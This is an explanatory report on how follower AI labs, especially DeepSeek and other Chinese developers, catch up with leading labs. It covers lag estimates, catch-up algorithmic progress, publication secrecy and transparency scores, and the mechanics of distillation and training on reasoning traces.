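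R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. To make R1, DeepSeek trained the model on a few thousand tidied-up examples before reinforcement learning, then fine-tuned it on about 800,000 examples, mostly reasoning that its own models had produced, and finished with a shorter round of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek published scores for both R1 and o1 on 11 benchmarks, and o1 won six. Epoch AI suspects that o1 was a little better than these scores suggest, because companies tend to publish the comparisons that suit them. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had trained on OpenAI's outputs. But a researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* said that other labs' replications suggest R1's recipe works without those outputs.

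The follower seems to have used much less compute than the leader. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations), most of it for pre-training V3, and that o1 took ten times as much. The o1 figure is a guess that assumes OpenAI started from GPT-4o and used fairly little compute for the reasoning stage.

The reasoning stage seems to have cost DeepSeek less than outsiders first thought. In early 2025 Epoch AI estimated the cost at around $1 million, but had to assume that each training step used 1,024 questions with 64 answers apiece. A later, fuller version of DeepSeek's paper reports 32 questions with 16 answers apiece, or 1/128 as many answers. An unofficial summary, *DeepSeek R1*, lists a total of 147,000 chip-hours, or about $294,000 at $2 an hour. That is less than 6% of the chip-hours DeepSeek reported for training V3. These figures exclude failed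 experiments and salaries.

This case is therefore a poor guide to how quickly followers could repeat other breakthroughs. The new step was cheap and came after the expensive training of the base model. To repeat a breakthrough in pre-training, a follower would also have to pay for a new base model. Other labs took a year to match GPT-4, which was a new base model.

### Whether the repeats would have come anyway

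A rival that quickly matches a breakthrough may have been close to it already, so a short interval doesn't prove copying. DeepSeek claimed to match o1-preview within about ten weeks, well before R1. A commenter on the forum post *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding*, writing 74 days after OpenAI's announcement, warned that models which look equal on benchmarks often disappoint in use. Epoch AI repeats a rumour that Anthropic had reproduced the method about two weeks after o1's announcement. If that is true, Anthropic must already have had most of the pieces in place, because two weeks is too short to build the necessary training tasks and software from scratch. Anthropic and OpenAI both made jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, too close together for either to learn from the other's launch.

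GPT-3 is the only case where someone has tried to estimate what would have happened without the demonstration. Cottier (2022), in *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, guesses that knowing about GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's and Google's work on larger language models by six months, with a 90% confidence interval of one to 18 months. On his central estimate, DeepMind's Gopher would have come about 13 months after GPT-3 instead of seven. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind, told him that the Gopher team had started scaling up its models soon after October 2019, well before GPT-3 came out, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push".

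Cottier could not tell whether the push came from inside knowledge, the published paper or the excitement afterwards. The excitement peaked some time after the paper, when people outside OpenAI had access to the model and posted what it could do on Twitter. That fits the idea that seeing what the model could do mattered more than reading about it. But Cottier's estimate rests on a few conversations and his own judgement, and its range includes both almost no effect and an effect of a year and a half.

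Cottier's central estimate of six months is long compared with the lags measured today, but it also implies that the well-equipped rivals would have made the breakthrough themselves within about a year. The estimate is for DeepMind and Google, which already had the compute. A lab that has to ask its investors to fund each large training run may depend more on someone else going first.

### The Soviet atomic bomb

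Historians have had longer to study a similar question about the atomic bomb. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own about four years later, in August 1949. By then, it knew that a bomb was possible and had learned a good deal from spies about how to build one.

Soviet physicists suspected an American atomic bomb project before they had proof. In 1942 one of them, Georgy Flerov, noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project. A small laboratory started work the next year. Two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, Stalin put his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, in charge of a crash programme with priority for money, labour and materials. The bombing increased the scale of the Soviet effort, but no one can reliably estimate how many years it saved, because spies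 had been reporting on the American project since 1941 and their reports had already helped start the Soviet one.

The spies' contribution is easier to estimate. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, passed on a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was essentially a copy of it. David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) concludes that this intelligence saved the Soviet Union about two or three years, since it could have built a bomb without it by 1951 or 1952. Other estimates are often lower, at one or two years. Soviet scientists repeated much of the work anyway, partly because Beria did not trust the reports, and they still had to find uranium and build reactors. In 1951 they tested a lighter and more powerful bomb of their own design.

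British scientists had worked at Los Alamos and knew both that the bomb worked and roughly how. Yet Britain tested its first bomb in October 1952, three years after the Soviet Union, which had given its programme more people and a higher priority. As with GPT-3, resources seem to have mattered at least as much as knowledge in deciding who repeated the result first. The comparison with AI is limited, because an atomic bomb needed a new industry, whereas a lab that wants to repeat an AI result can often rent the chips and reuse most of its software.

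### How fast the cost of matching a past result falls

Another way to measure repeats is to track how much compute it takes over time to match a capability that someone has already reached. Second Thoughts' *China’s DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, which was probably better than the original GPT-4 in most ways and whose final training run reportedly cost only $5.5 million. Researchers call the general trend catch-up algorithmic progress, which is different from the catch-up rate in the equation for the gap.

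The highest recent figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI. For each of several score thresholds on Artificial Analysis's index, it fits a trend line through the models that reached the threshold with less training compute than any before them. The compute needed to reach a threshold falls 16-fold a year on the median line, and 57-fold on an average that gives more weight to thresholds with better data. The paper's estimate for the following year is about 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200.

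Ho and colleagues, most of them at Epoch AI, get lower figures by a different route. They estimate how much a model's capability, C, rises with its training compute, F, using

C = k log F + b

The term k is the benefit of more compute, estimated from families of Meta's Llama models trained with the same recipe at different sizes. The term b covers everything else, mainly better algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). With Δb = 0.297 and k = 0.168, that factor is about six a year. Estimates range from 1 to 50 because three Llama families give quite different values of k. For the most efficient models, rather than the most capable, the central estimate is nine.

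If the compute needed to reach a given result falls by a factor of r each year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute can match the leader's result after 12 / log₁₀(r) months.

| Estimate | Fall per year | Months until a tenth of the compute is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 6× | 15 |
| Ho and colleagues, most efficient models | 9× | 13 |
| MIRI, median | 16× | 10 |
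| MIRI, overall judgement | 20× | 9 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 57× | 7 |

The higher rates fit the measured lags of four to nine months better, as long as followers train with roughly a tenth of the leaders' compute. Individual cases can be much faster. R1 matched o1 with perhaps a tenth of the compute in about four months, which would mean the compute required falls several hundredfold in a year. Nobody thinks that is the general trend. The first lab to reach a capability often uses more compute than it needs to, so the first follower can easily use less.

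In the comments under the full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one critic of MIRI's figures pointed out that the rates for single thresholds ranged from barely more than 1 to more than 19,000 a year, which suggested that the method was unreliable. The critic also thought that later models seemed to need less training compute partly because developers tune them to benchmarks, and partly because reasoning models shift some of their computing from training to answering questions. Removing two suspect models lowered the average from 57 to 44 and left the median at 16. The critic still expected a fall of about 13-fold over the next year on the same measure, so the two sides were fairly close. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some of the assumptions behind such estimates could change them nearly tenfold, and that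 much of the progress may come from better data.

The difference between the two sets of estimates may not measure the benefit of following. MIRI's method includes everything that helps a later model match an earlier one, such as proof that the goal is possible, published methods and training on other models' outputs. Ho and colleagues tried to leave out models distilled from others, and wanted to measure progress at the frontier. But when they tried a direct method much like MIRI's, they got a median of about ten and a range from 2 to 400. With ranges that wide, the choice of method alone could explain the difference between six and 16.

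## What published research passed on, and what changed when leaders published less

Rivals can learn from a paper how to do what a launch only shows is possible. Papers on new models usually describe an idea, how to implement it and the settings the researchers chose, such as the number of layers in the network. Some also list failed experiments, so readers can avoid repeating them. Few come with the training data, and it is hard to write down the engineering skill needed to keep thousands of chips working on one model for weeks.

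### What leaders' papers taught up to 2022

In 2017 eight researchers, most of them at Google, introduced a network design called the Transformer in *Attention Is All You Need*. Nearly all of today's language models use a version of it. Older designs read a sentence word by word, while a Transformer compares all the words with one another at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. The researchers listed the number and size of the layers, the formula for the learning rate (how far each error shifts the weights) and the training time, which for their larger model was three and a half days on eight chips. They also changed one part at a time and reported how the results changed. Google released code, and the training text was a public collection of translated sentences, so readers had nearly everything they needed to reproduce the work. A year later OpenAI, then a follower,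 used the design for its first GPT model.

Papers on scaling laws helped developers to plan. In January 2020 OpenAI published experiments on how a model's loss, its average error when predicting the next word, falls as the model, its training text and its compute grow. For compute C the trend was roughly

loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times the compute therefore lowers the loss by about 11%. A developer could train a few small models, fit a line to their losses and estimate the loss of a much more expensive one. OpenAI's researchers also advised putting most of any extra compute into a bigger model. By their formula, a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about 5.4 times larger on less than twice as much text.

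That advice turned out to be wrong. In March 2022 DeepMind reported on more than 400 training runs and concluded that the model and its text should grow in step, with about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) for each parameter. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so a model with N parameters needs

C ≈ 6 × N × 20N = 120N²

OpenAI used about 3.15 × 10²³ operations to train GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. By DeepMind's rule, the same amount of computation would have produced a better model with about 51 billion parameters and a trillion tokens. Any lab that read the paper learned this without paying for 400 training runs. Meta drew on it for its first Llama models, released in February 2023.

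The GPT-3 paper, from May 2020, was detailed but had larger gaps. OpenAI listed the sizes of eight versions, the settings, and how much of the training text came from each source. It did not release the text, and it identified two of the sources only as Books1 and Books2. It said little about how to keep such a large training run going. Meta provided some of this information in 2022 by publishing its engineers' logbook for OPT-175B, its replication of GPT-3. Broken hardware had forced the engineers to restart the run by hand at least 35 times in two months. When training became unstable, they lowered the learning rate and went back to an earlier copy of the model.

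Studies of ordinary AI papers give a rough idea of how much such gaps matter. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman et al., 2026) cites a team that reproduced six of seven papers that shared both code and data, but only five of 15 that shared data alone. Another researcher tried to rebuild the methods of 255 papers from scratch and succeeded with 63% of them. Most of these papers would have needed far less compute and engineering than a large language model does, so a follower with only a paper about a leading model probably has worse odds.

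A lab also needs its own expertise to use a paper. Economists call this absorptive capacity. Some published ideas help the richest labs most. Epoch AI points out that the Transformer's advantage grows with training compute, so a follower with few chips gains less from it than a leader does.

### How leaders became more secretive

OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that it expected to publish less for safety and security reasons. The clearest change came in March 2023 with the GPT-4 technical report. The report is almost 100 pages long, mostly on test results and safety, but OpenAI left out the model's size and architecture, and the hardware, compute, data and method used to train it. It cited competition and safety as its reasons. It did disclose that it had predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with no more than a thousandth of the compute, but did not explain how. Ilya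 Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told The Verge that sharing so much research in earlier years had been a mistake.

Google began publishing less at about the same time. In April 2022 it had published the size of its language model PaLM (540 billion parameters), the make-up of the training data and the hardware. Its May 2023 report on PaLM 2 gave neither the size nor the details of the architecture. That month Slashdot (2023) linked to a newspaper report that Google had shared its AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up.

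DeepMind had been one of the biggest sources of influential research. Sifted cites an estimate that it produced 12% of the most-cited AI papers of 2022. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made publishing harder, based on interviews with seven of its current and former scientists (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). Some papers now had to wait six months, and researchers needed several approvals (*Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge*, 2025). One researcher told the newspaper, "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now" (quoted in Xataka On, *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*).

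Some of the research that DeepMind held back would have taught followers little about building a model. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* mentions research that made Google's own models look weak, and research on weaknesses in OpenAI's. A six-month wait also delays a follower by less than six months if the follower would not have been ready to use the technique immediately. The change in priorities seems to have gone further since then. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that most of the AlphaFold papers' original authors had moved to other work within the past year, as Google overhauled its research strategy (PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*).

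Meta stayed open for longer. In July 2024 it published a long paper on Llama 3, covering the data, the hardware and what went wrong, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote an essay in favour of open models. It announced Llama 4 in April 2025 with a blog post and a model card. A year later, Epoch AI wrote that Meta reportedly planned to keep its next model closed and release open versions "eventually".

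### The Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and several other universities have tried to measure such changes with the Foundation Model Transparency Index. It gives a company one point for each of 100 kinds of information it discloses about its main model.

| Edition | Average score | Companies | Top score | Who gathered the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 37 | 10 | 54 | The index team, from public sources |
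| May 2024 | 58 | 14 | 85 | The companies, in reports to the team |
| December 2025 | 41 | 13 | 95 | Seven companies; the team for the other six |

These averages are hard to compare. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) kept only nine of the previous year's 100 indicators unchanged and made some of the others stricter. Much of the rise in 2024 came from asking companies to write their own reports, in which they disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Four companies also entered the index for the first time in 2025, and all scored below average: DeepSeek got 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Without those four the average would be about 49, so they account for roughly half of the 17-point fall.

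The large developers scored lower than in 2024. Amazon lost two points, Anthropic five, Google six, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 (from 60 to 31, as Stanford HAI reported) and Mistral 37. Part of the decline comes from stricter marking and part from developers disclosing less. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025, even though it had one of the highest scores in both years.

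Most of the index has little to do with copying, since companies also earn points for things like whistleblower policies and statistics on who uses their models. A follower would care most about the 34 indicators on what goes into a model, such as data, compute and training methods. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each scored three points or fewer on those. OpenAI and Google scored zero for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. The 2025 edition was still the newest in October 2026, when Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) covered it.

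### Counting papers

Counts of papers also suggest that companies' share of AI research papers has fallen, but the decline began before GPT-4. Coakley and colleagues used language models to classify 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences. The share with at least one author from industry peaked between 2018 and 2021 and had dropped noticeably by 2024. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that industry funded 0.6% of AI papers in 1998 and 9% in 2022, but that its share had been falling since 2020. The five conferences accepted ten times as many papers in 2024 as in 2014, so companies' share could have fallen even if they didn't write fewer papers.

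The kind of paper companies publish matters more than the number, and Coakley and colleagues suspect that the kind has changed. They suggest that companies may now submit essentially academic research, with code that no longer gives them a competitive edge. Meanwhile, the share of papers across the field that came with both code and data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. A follower therefore now has far more usable public research to draw on, but less of it comes from work on the leaders' newest models.

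John Ioannidis of Stanford University and his team searched for papers by 317 AI start-ups that had each been worth over $1 billion while privately owned. China Science Daily's *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (2026) reports that more than half had never published a paper with one of their own researchers as first or corresponding author. OpenAI's papers received almost 40% of all the citations in the data, but only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had published five or more such papers. The team did not count blog posts and technical reports, where many AI companies now announce their results, so its figures understate how much outsiders can read.

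The same article explains why companies have little reason to publish. Nur Ahmed of the University of Arkansas points out that drug companies can publish a discovery and still protect it with a patent, whereas AI companies often gain little from disclosure. Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Alberta says the Transformer has become a cautionary tale. Google patented parts of it, but nobody paid Google to use it.

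### What leaders still publish

Leaders still publish a system card or model card with most major releases, describing how they tested the model and what safety measures they took. Free Systems' *Model Cards* has collected dozens of them, including cards for 2026 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Labs sometimes publish them late. In April 2025 Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a card, and that OpenAI had published the card for its Deep Research tool weeks after the launch. A follower can learn from a card what a model can do and which tests the leader trusts, but very little about how to build it, so cards mostly strengthen the proof that something is possible.

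Leaders seem to think that even test results can reveal something useful to competitors. In October 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish because they were worried about trade secrets (as described in Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*).

Leaders also publish safety research, some of which has helped others build better models. A leader can therefore pass on useful techniques even if it keeps its architecture secret. In early 2022 OpenAI described how to make a model do what users want by training it on people's judgements of its answers. People preferred a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The method soon became standard across the industry. In December 2022 Anthropic published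 Constitutional AI, which replaces many of the human judgements with those of a model that follows a written list of principles. Two years later DeepSeek wrote that it had used this approach in training V3.

### Followers' own reports

Chinese developers now publish much of the technical detail that American leaders used to. DeepSeek's report on V3 covers the architecture, the training software and the number of chip-hours. Its R1 paper also describes failed attempts to train a second model to grade each step of the reasoning and to search through a tree of possible answers, as chess programs do. Other labs could read this and use their compute elsewhere. OpenAI published no comparable account of o1.

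Followers use each other's reports. Moonshot wrote that the architecture of Kimi K2, released in July 2025, was similar to that of DeepSeek-V3. Alibaba's Qwen team also publishes reports on its open models. *Investigating Industry--Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which studies companies' joint work with universities, counts 544 conference papers by Alibaba and 203 by Tencent, compared with 98 by Meta and 57 by Google. These figures probably show only how much the companies collaborate, since Google's total is far too low to include all its papers. Larger American companies read the Chinese reports too. In January 2025 The Information reported that Meta had set up several teams to find out how DeepSeek had trained its models so cheaply.

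The followers' reports leave out data, just as the GPT-3 paper did. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full data recipe that the official definition of open-source AI requires. After DeepSeek released R1, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face started a public project to rebuild the missing data and training code.

A lab that learns from DeepSeek's papers may be learning indirectly from the American leaders, even if it looks independent of them. The Chinese labs also still benefit from what leaders published years ago. DeepSeek's V3 combines many small expert networks, of which only a few work on any one word, an approach that Google's researchers developed for large language networks in 2017. DeepSeek adapted its reinforcement-learning method, GRPO, from one that OpenAI published the same year. V3's training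 also includes predicting several words at once, an idea that DeepSeek credits to a 2024 paper from Meta. Leaders cannot withdraw what they have already published, so secrecy may not fully affect followers until they have used up the older work.

### Whether secrecy slowed followers

If followers had learned mainly from papers, their lags should have grown after leaders stopped describing their models. Epoch AI's index of Chinese and American models begins in 2023, the year GPT-4 appeared, so it offers no comparison with the earlier, more open years. The lag it records peaked at 14 months in May 2024, which fits the idea that secrecy slowed followers, but it then shortened even though the leaders were no more open. On Arena, the gap between the best open and closed models fell from 8% in January 2024 to 0.5% that August. By March 2026 it was back up to 3.3%, according to Mozilla figures reported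 in @IT's *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差* (2026).

The effect of secrecy is hard to separate from other changes in those years. OpenAI almost certainly used far more compute on GPT-4 than any Chinese lab had used at the time, and the United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Either could explain why GPT-4 took so long to match. Later, followers could pay for access to several leading models and train on their outputs, which might have made up for leaders publishing less.

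The equation for the gap shows how an unchanged lag could hide a real effect. Suppose the catch-up rate c is the sum of the contributions from papers and from every other channel. In this invented example, the leader gains 15 points a year and the follower would gain 5 with nothing to copy.

| Situation | From papers | From other channels | Total catch-up rate | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers matter, leaders are open | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 months |
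| Leaders publish less, nothing replaces papers | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 8 months |
| Leaders publish less, other channels grow | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 4 months |
| Papers matter little, leaders are open | 0.2 | 1.8 | 2 | 4 months |
| Papers matter little, leaders publish nothing | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 4.4 months |

In the third row the lag is the same as before, but secrecy still slows the follower. If leaders published openly and the other channels grew by the same amount, its catch-up rate would be 3 and its lag only 2.7 months. In the last row secrecy makes almost no difference because the follower learned little from papers to begin with, but the lag there is also about four months.

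The case that secrecy has slowed followers rests partly on research from other industries. The economist Heidi Williams (2013) compared human genes that the company Celera had sequenced first, and protected as its property for up to two years, with genes that a public project had sequenced. Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development on its genes by 20 to 30%. Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2023) studied a 1999 American law that made most patents public about two years earlier. Later inventors then cited the patents more often and sooner. These studies measure how much others build on a discovery, so they are weaker evidence of how far a determined rival falls behind. Nobody seems to have done a comparable study of AI labs.

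The groups that copied DeepMind's protein models were in a position closer to that of a following AI lab. In May 2024 DeepMind described AlphaFold 3 in detail in the journal *Nature* but did not release its code. By November, Baidu, the start-up Chai Discovery and researchers at MIT had released similar models. The missing code delayed them by at most about six months, which suggests that the detailed description gave them most of what they needed. Leaders in language models now withhold that kind of description.

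Some evidence suggests that secrecy matters little to followers. GPT-3 had a detailed paper, yet Cottier found that a lack of compute and skilled people held back its replication. DeepSeek matched o1 without OpenAI's recipe. Epoch AI argues that many of the most notable advances came from OpenAI and Google, but doubts that replicating them could make up for having a tenth of the compute. Leaders have published little about their top models for more than three years, yet followers are still only months behind. Followers can evidently manage without the leaders' newest papers, though they may need to run more experiments and may lag somewhat further behind.

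To decide between these accounts, it would help to know when a leader first used each important technique, when anyone published it and when it appeared in followers' models. If followers tended to adopt published techniques soon after publication and unpublished ones much later, papers would matter a great deal. Leaders know when they first used a technique but rarely say. DeepMind's embargo could serve as an experiment because it delayed some papers by six months and not others, but only Google knows which.

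Outsiders could already do some of this work by counting the methods that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba cite in successive reports and noting who published each one and when. If most still came from papers American labs published before 2023, the followers would be relying on old research. If newer work by other Chinese labs had replaced those papers, the followers would have less to lose from further secrecy. Citations would miss anything a lab learned from rumours or new hires, but comparing the stages of training could help with that. The outputs of leaders' models are less useful in pre-training than in fine-tuning, so a follower hurt by the loss of papers should need noticeably more compute than the leaders to pre-train an equally good base model, even if its finished assistant scored almost as well.

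## How training on another model's outputs works

A follower that can't find out how a leader built a model can still ask the model questions and train on its answers. People now call this distillation, but the word originally meant a narrower method that outsiders usually can't use.

### The original method

In the mid-2010s Google's most accurate models were too slow and expensive to run for millions of users. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) described a way to pass what a big model had learned to a small one, by training the small model to match the probabilities that the big one gave to every possible answer. Even the probabilities of wrong answers contain information about which things are similar. A good image model might give a photo of a BMW a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but it will give it a far smaller chance of being a carrot.

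A model of this kind gives each possible output i a raw score zᵢ, and turns the scores into probabilities with

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, normally 1, and a higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. For a language model, the possible outputs are the words that could come next. Suppose the text so far is "She poured milk over her", and the teacher gives "cereal" a score of 6, "pancakes" 4 and "laptop" 0. Two hypothetical students continue the same sentence.

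| Next word | Teacher, T = 1 | Teacher, T = 4 | Student A, T = 1 | Student B, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cereal | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| pancakes | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| laptop | 0.002 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

If the real sentence ends in "cereal", ordinary training uses only the probability of that word, so both students get the same penalty, −log 0.60 = 0.51. Distillation compares each student with the teacher's whole column. With p for the teacher's probabilities and q for the student's, the penalty is −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ, which is 0.58 for student A and 0.81 for student B. Student B has to change more because it gives laptops a higher probability than pancakes.

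At a temperature of 1 the teacher's opinion of "laptop" barely affects the sum. Raising the temperature makes the unlikely words count for more. Hinton and his colleagues also found it helped to keep some ordinary training on the right answer y, with a small weight λ, so the full loss is

L = −T² Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ − λ log q_y

The first part uses the raised temperature for both models, and the second part uses a temperature of 1. The factor T² keeps the first part's influence from shrinking as the temperature rises.

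"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" (2015) tested whether a small network could learn from a larger one's probabilities, using a standard test of reading 10,000 handwritten digits. The large network made 67 errors, and the small one, trained alone, made 146. When the small network also learned to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. The researchers then removed every 3 from the small network's training data. After they adjusted one number that had made it too reluctant to answer "3", it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities that the large network gave to "3" when it saw other digits.

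### What an outsider gets instead

Customers of a leading model normally get only its text. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert points out that this rules out distillation in the technical sense, and he prefers to call the current practice training on synthetic data.

Each word a model writes is a random draw from its probabilities, and a student that trains on a drawn word y gets the penalty −log q_y. Over many draws, the penalty averages −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ, the same quantity as before at a temperature of 1. An outsider therefore gets a noisy version of the original signal. The noise matters because long answers almost never pass through the same point twice, so the student usually sees only one word at each point instead of the probabilities of all the alternatives.

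Developers can use a teacher in several ways, and they differ in who writes the text and in how much access they need.

| Method | Who writes the text | What the teacher supplies | Can an outsider do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching probabilities | Anyone | A probability for every possible next word | Only if the teacher's weights are public |
| Training on answers | Teacher | Finished answers | Yes |
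| Training on reasoning traces | Teacher | The working as well as the answer | Only where the developer shows the working |
| Using the teacher as a grader | Student | A score or a ranking | Yes |
| On-policy distillation | Student | Probabilities for each word the student wrote | In the usual form, only if the teacher's weights are public |

### Training on answers

Early experiments with answers alone were discouraging. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained open models on ChatGPT's replies. According to *What "Distillation" Actually Does for Chinese AI Companies* (2026), increasing the training text from 25 million to 150 million tokens gave a 13-billion-parameter student essentially no gain on tests of general knowledge, programming and school mathematics. The student picked up ChatGPT's style but not its ability. Style also turned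 out to require little training data. The LIMA project, also from 2023, trained a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on only 1,000 well-chosen examples, and judges rated its answers as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of comparisons.

Most of the conditions behind the 2023 result have changed. ChatGPT's replies then showed little of the reasoning behind their answers, while today's reasoning models write pages of it. Students now start from much stronger base models. Developers also use more data. Epoch AI thinks that roughly 4 billion tokens are enough to distill DeepSeek-R1, about 27 times as many as in Gudibande's largest dataset.

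At least one experiment changed only the first of these conditions. In *When Does Reasoning Matter?* (2025), researchers trained five Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on answers from one large teacher whose reasoning they could switch on or off. The students trained on reasoning generally did better, most clearly in mathematics and coding. Gudibande and colleagues had advised open developers to build better base models, and that part of their work has held up, since nearly all the later successes start from good ones.

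### Training on reasoning traces

A reasoning trace is the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. DeepSeek ran the best-known experiment with traces in January 2025, using its own R1 as the teacher. According to TheSequence's *The Trace Is the Teacher* (2026), DeepSeek generated about 800,000 worked solutions, kept the correct and readable ones, and fine-tuned open Qwen and Llama models on them without reinforcement learning. Epoch AI compares R1 with the Qwen2.5 students on AIME (a school mathematics competition), MATH (easier competition problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science).

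| Model | Parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion in use at a time | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student scored seven points below its teacher on AIME and nine below on GPQA. DeepSeek also trained the same 32-billion-parameter base model with reinforcement learning alone. That version scored 47.0% on AIME, about 26 points below the distilled one, according to a table in *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

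The Economist's article on Chinese developers, in the Hindustan Times, gives a lower pair of figures. It says a small DeepSeek model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after the model was trained on 800,000 of R1's examples, and credits a study in the July 2026 *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics*. The article doesn't name the paper or the test, or give the student's size. A score of 45.8% would fall between those of DeepSeek's 1.5B and 7B students on AIME, but the figures can't be properly compared without those details.

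*Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?* (2026), in the same *Findings* volume, reports large gains from fewer than 920 examples. An earlier version, *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025), describes the experiment in detail. Hu, Lu and colleagues collected one solution from R1 for each of the 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023, and kept the roughly 15% that were wrong. Then they fine-tuned the Qwen2.5-32B base model on these solutions and compared it with three models that other teams had trained from the same base by reinforcement learning alone.

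| Test | Base model | Best of three RL-only models | Distilled on 920 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16.8% | 50.6% | 61.2% |
| AIME 2025 | 8.3% | 33.3% | 50.0% |
| GPQA (hardest set) | 34.9% | 57.7% | 60.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 52.3% | 70.9% | 75.1% |

The distillation took a few hours on 16 chips, while training by reinforcement learning alone typically takes more than 64 chips and over two days. This comparison leaves out the computing used to build R1. The training problems came from earlier years of the exam that the researchers used as a test. That probably helped, but it can't explain the gains on science and general subjects.

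So few solutions can't have taught the model much mathematics, but they changed how it worked through problems. The reinforcement-learning models tended to follow numbered steps towards an answer, while the distilled model, like R1, often went back to check its work or tried another approach, with words such as "wait" and "alternatively". When the researchers blocked those words, the score on AIME 2024 fell from 61.2% to 50.3%, and in at least one answer the model used Chinese for the same purpose. The simplest explanation is that the base model already had most of the knowledge it needed, and the traces taught it to use that knowledge better.

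Larger sets still help, especially on hard problems. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) lists open collections of traces ranging from 1,000 questions to 3.2 million solutions, and the largest was used to train the winner of a mathematics prize for AI models. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) compares students trained on the 1,000-question set with DeepSeek's own students, which were trained on a much larger set. At 32 billion parameters, both scored 60% on GPQA, but on AIME the student trained on the small set scored 37% and DeepSeek's scored 83%. At 1.5 billion parameters, the small-set student was far behind even on MATH, with 43% against 82%.

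The student that scored that 83% is the same one that scores 72.6% in DeepSeek's figures. AIME has only 30 questions a year, so each question is worth 3.3 points and a single run can easily score ten points above or below the model's average. Differences of a few points mean little unless the researchers averaged many runs, as Hu and colleagues did.

### Using the teacher as a grader

A teacher can also judge answers that the student wrote. This helps in reinforcement learning when no program can check the result, for example when the task is to write a clear letter.

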